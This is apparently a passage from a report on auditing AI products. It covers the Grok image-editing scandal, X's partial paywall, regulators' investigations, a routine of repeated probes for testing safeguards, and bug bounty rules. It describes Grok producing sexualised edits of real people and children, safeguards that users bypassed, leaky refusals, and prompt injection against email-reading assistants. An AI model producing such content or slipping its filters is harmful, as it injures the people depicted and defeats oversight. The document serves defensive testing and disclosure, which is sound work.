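In the Grok scandal, X restricted one way of reaching the image editor and left others open. People could request an edit by tagging Grok in a public reply to a post, or by pressing and holding an image in X's mobile app. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported that by 26 December 2025, X's website also showed an edit button when someone moved the mouse over a picture. Grok also had its own app and website.

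At the start of January, X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishment may deter some people, but it comes after the content has been made. X then made two changes to the product itself.

| Way to reach the editor | From 9 January 2026 | From about 15 January 2026 |
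|---|---|---|
| Public replies to Grok on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with a block on putting real people in revealing clothing |
| Edit button on X's website | Still free | Unclear, because X announced the block for "the Grok account" |
| Press and hold in X's app | Still free | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Separate Grok app and website | Still free | Not mentioned in X's quoted statement |

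The table combines several reports. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) confirmed that the separate app stayed free, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same about the separate website. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* verified that nonsubscribers could still edit pictures on X itself. Those edits didn't appear in the public feed, so the first change mostly stopped Grok from posting abusive images publicly.

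A paywall is also a poor safeguard against this kind of abuse. Linking requests to a payment may help the police, but a subscriber could still ask for the same image. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective".

The second change was better because it blocked a type of edit for everyone, including subscribers. But TechSpot noted reports that people could get around it easily.

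A tester could have found the gaps on 9 January without creating anything abusive. The first restriction depended only on payment, so they could have requested a harmless edit, such as a new background, from an unpaid account through each route. The second restriction needs a more careful test, such as requesting a mild example of the forbidden edit on a photo of an adult colleague who has agreed to it. Nobody should try to produce sexual images of children as a test, because making them is a crime in many countries. Steel and colleagues left that category out of their audit because of its legal status.

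Regulators moved quickly at first. The British government told Ofcom to consider every option, including an effective ban, after the Internet Watch Foundation found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation within days of the paywall. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own case later in January.

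The investigations have taken much longer than the changes to the product. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October, and no final decision by either regulator was found as of 5 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The ban may make a violation easier to prove, but someone still has to check every way users can reach the editor.

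### A routine for checking released products

A full matched test takes too long to repeat after every update, but a small set of fixed requests, called probes, can show whether a safeguard layer has disappeared.

1. For each surface, write 20 harmful probes suited to what it produces and 10 legitimate ones that resemble them. Use the company's chatbot as one of the surfaces.
2. Run each probe three times in the released product, soon after launch, and keep the results as a baseline.
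3. Repeat the set whenever the model, the system instructions or the filters change, and whenever the company adds a button or opens the feature to a new country. Outsiders often can't see these changes, so they should also run it monthly.
4. Continue for two or three turns where the surface allows a conversation, to catch leaky refusals.
5. After a company reports a fix, add reworded versions of the failed probe.

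Repeating each probe matters because results vary. In 27% of the combinations that Steel and colleagues tested, one attempt obtained the harmful content and another with the same aim didn't. Some of that variation arose because the attacking model wrote new messages each time.

Twenty probes are enough to detect a missing filter but not a small decline. Suppose a feature normally fails 5% of the probes but would fail 40% without its filter. If the tester raises an alarm at five or more failures, a working feature would trigger a false alarm about once in 400 checks, and the tester would detect a missing filter about 95% of the time. But if the failure rate only doubled, from 5% to 10%, the tester would miss the change about 96% of the time. These figures assume that the probes are independent. They count each probe once, with the threshold based on the failure rate after all three runs.

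A company can also check directly that its filters are connected to each feature by setting them to block a harmless marker, much as antivirus makers use a test file. If the marker gets through in one feature, the filter isn't connected there. This doesn't show how well the filter recognises real abuse, so it can't replace the probes.

Each result needs enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

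| What to record | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Date, product version and route used | X's edit button and public replies had different limits |
| Model shown for each answer | ChatGPT's website switched between models during one audit |
| Account type, age setting and log-in status | Grok's first restriction applied only to people who didn't pay |
| Region | Google Translate's Advanced mode wasn't available everywhere |
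| Language | Chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of Spanish voting questions, against 14% in English |
| Full output and any warning | A product may block only part of the input |

The last row matters for assistants that read email or documents. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that Gemini may refuse to use any of the content, or may leave out the suspicious part and answer from the rest. If the tester saves only the answer, a partial one could look like a careless summary.

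Someone also has to keep running these tests. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand how AI affects politics. The same argument applies to fraud and harassment, because a model tested a few months ago may no longer be in use.

### What counts as a failure, and who should know

The team should agree on the answers before it runs the probes, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

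| Result | How to count it | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help in any run, even after a refusal | Failure | The product's owner and safety team, the same day |
| A required filter is missing, but the output is harmless | Failure | The engineers who run the product |
| The same harmful output appears through the bare API | Failure | The model's seller as well as the product team |
| A legitimate probe gets no useful answer | Over-refusal | The product's owner |
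| An error or an unexplained blank | No result yet | Nobody until the tester has repeated it |

The product team should be able to switch the feature off without waiting for the model's seller. If the harmful output is serious and its cause is unknown, switching the feature off is usually the best first step, because finding which layer failed may take days. The company should also tell other customers when the fault is in something they share, such as a filter.

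Outside testers have fewer options. Google's help page invites people to send feedback on unsafe Gemini answers, which is easy, but testers have little reason to expect a reply. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, often exclude unsafe answers.

Under the rules Google introduced for AI products in October 2025, getting a model to produce bad content didn't qualify, and Google directed those reports to the feedback button. A prompt injection could qualify if it harmed another person's account or data, such as by sending their emails to an attacker. The person who got Google Translate to chat had found nothing of that kind, so it made sense not to file a report.

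OpenAI's general bounty, launched in 2023, also excluded the content of a model's answers unless the problem had a separate security impact. But in 2024 Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for methods that defeated its safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. That is a good way to find weaknesses in safeguards against requests for help with weapons, but a report that a translator improved one scam message would probably not qualify. All of these rules are at least a year old, so a tester should read the current ones before submitting a report.

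Testers accepted into a programme may not get an answer either. Scott reports that a researcher who submitted the explicit content from Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's bounty received only automated replies. It is safer to send the report to the company's safety contact as well, with the full record and a date by which the tester intends to publish. The public version should name the surface and the kind of failure but leave out any wording that would help someone repeat it.

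AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how the group's 2024 research led to substantially more reliable safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot against German-language election misinformation. The group had less success examining other chatbots because it couldn't get enough access to their data.
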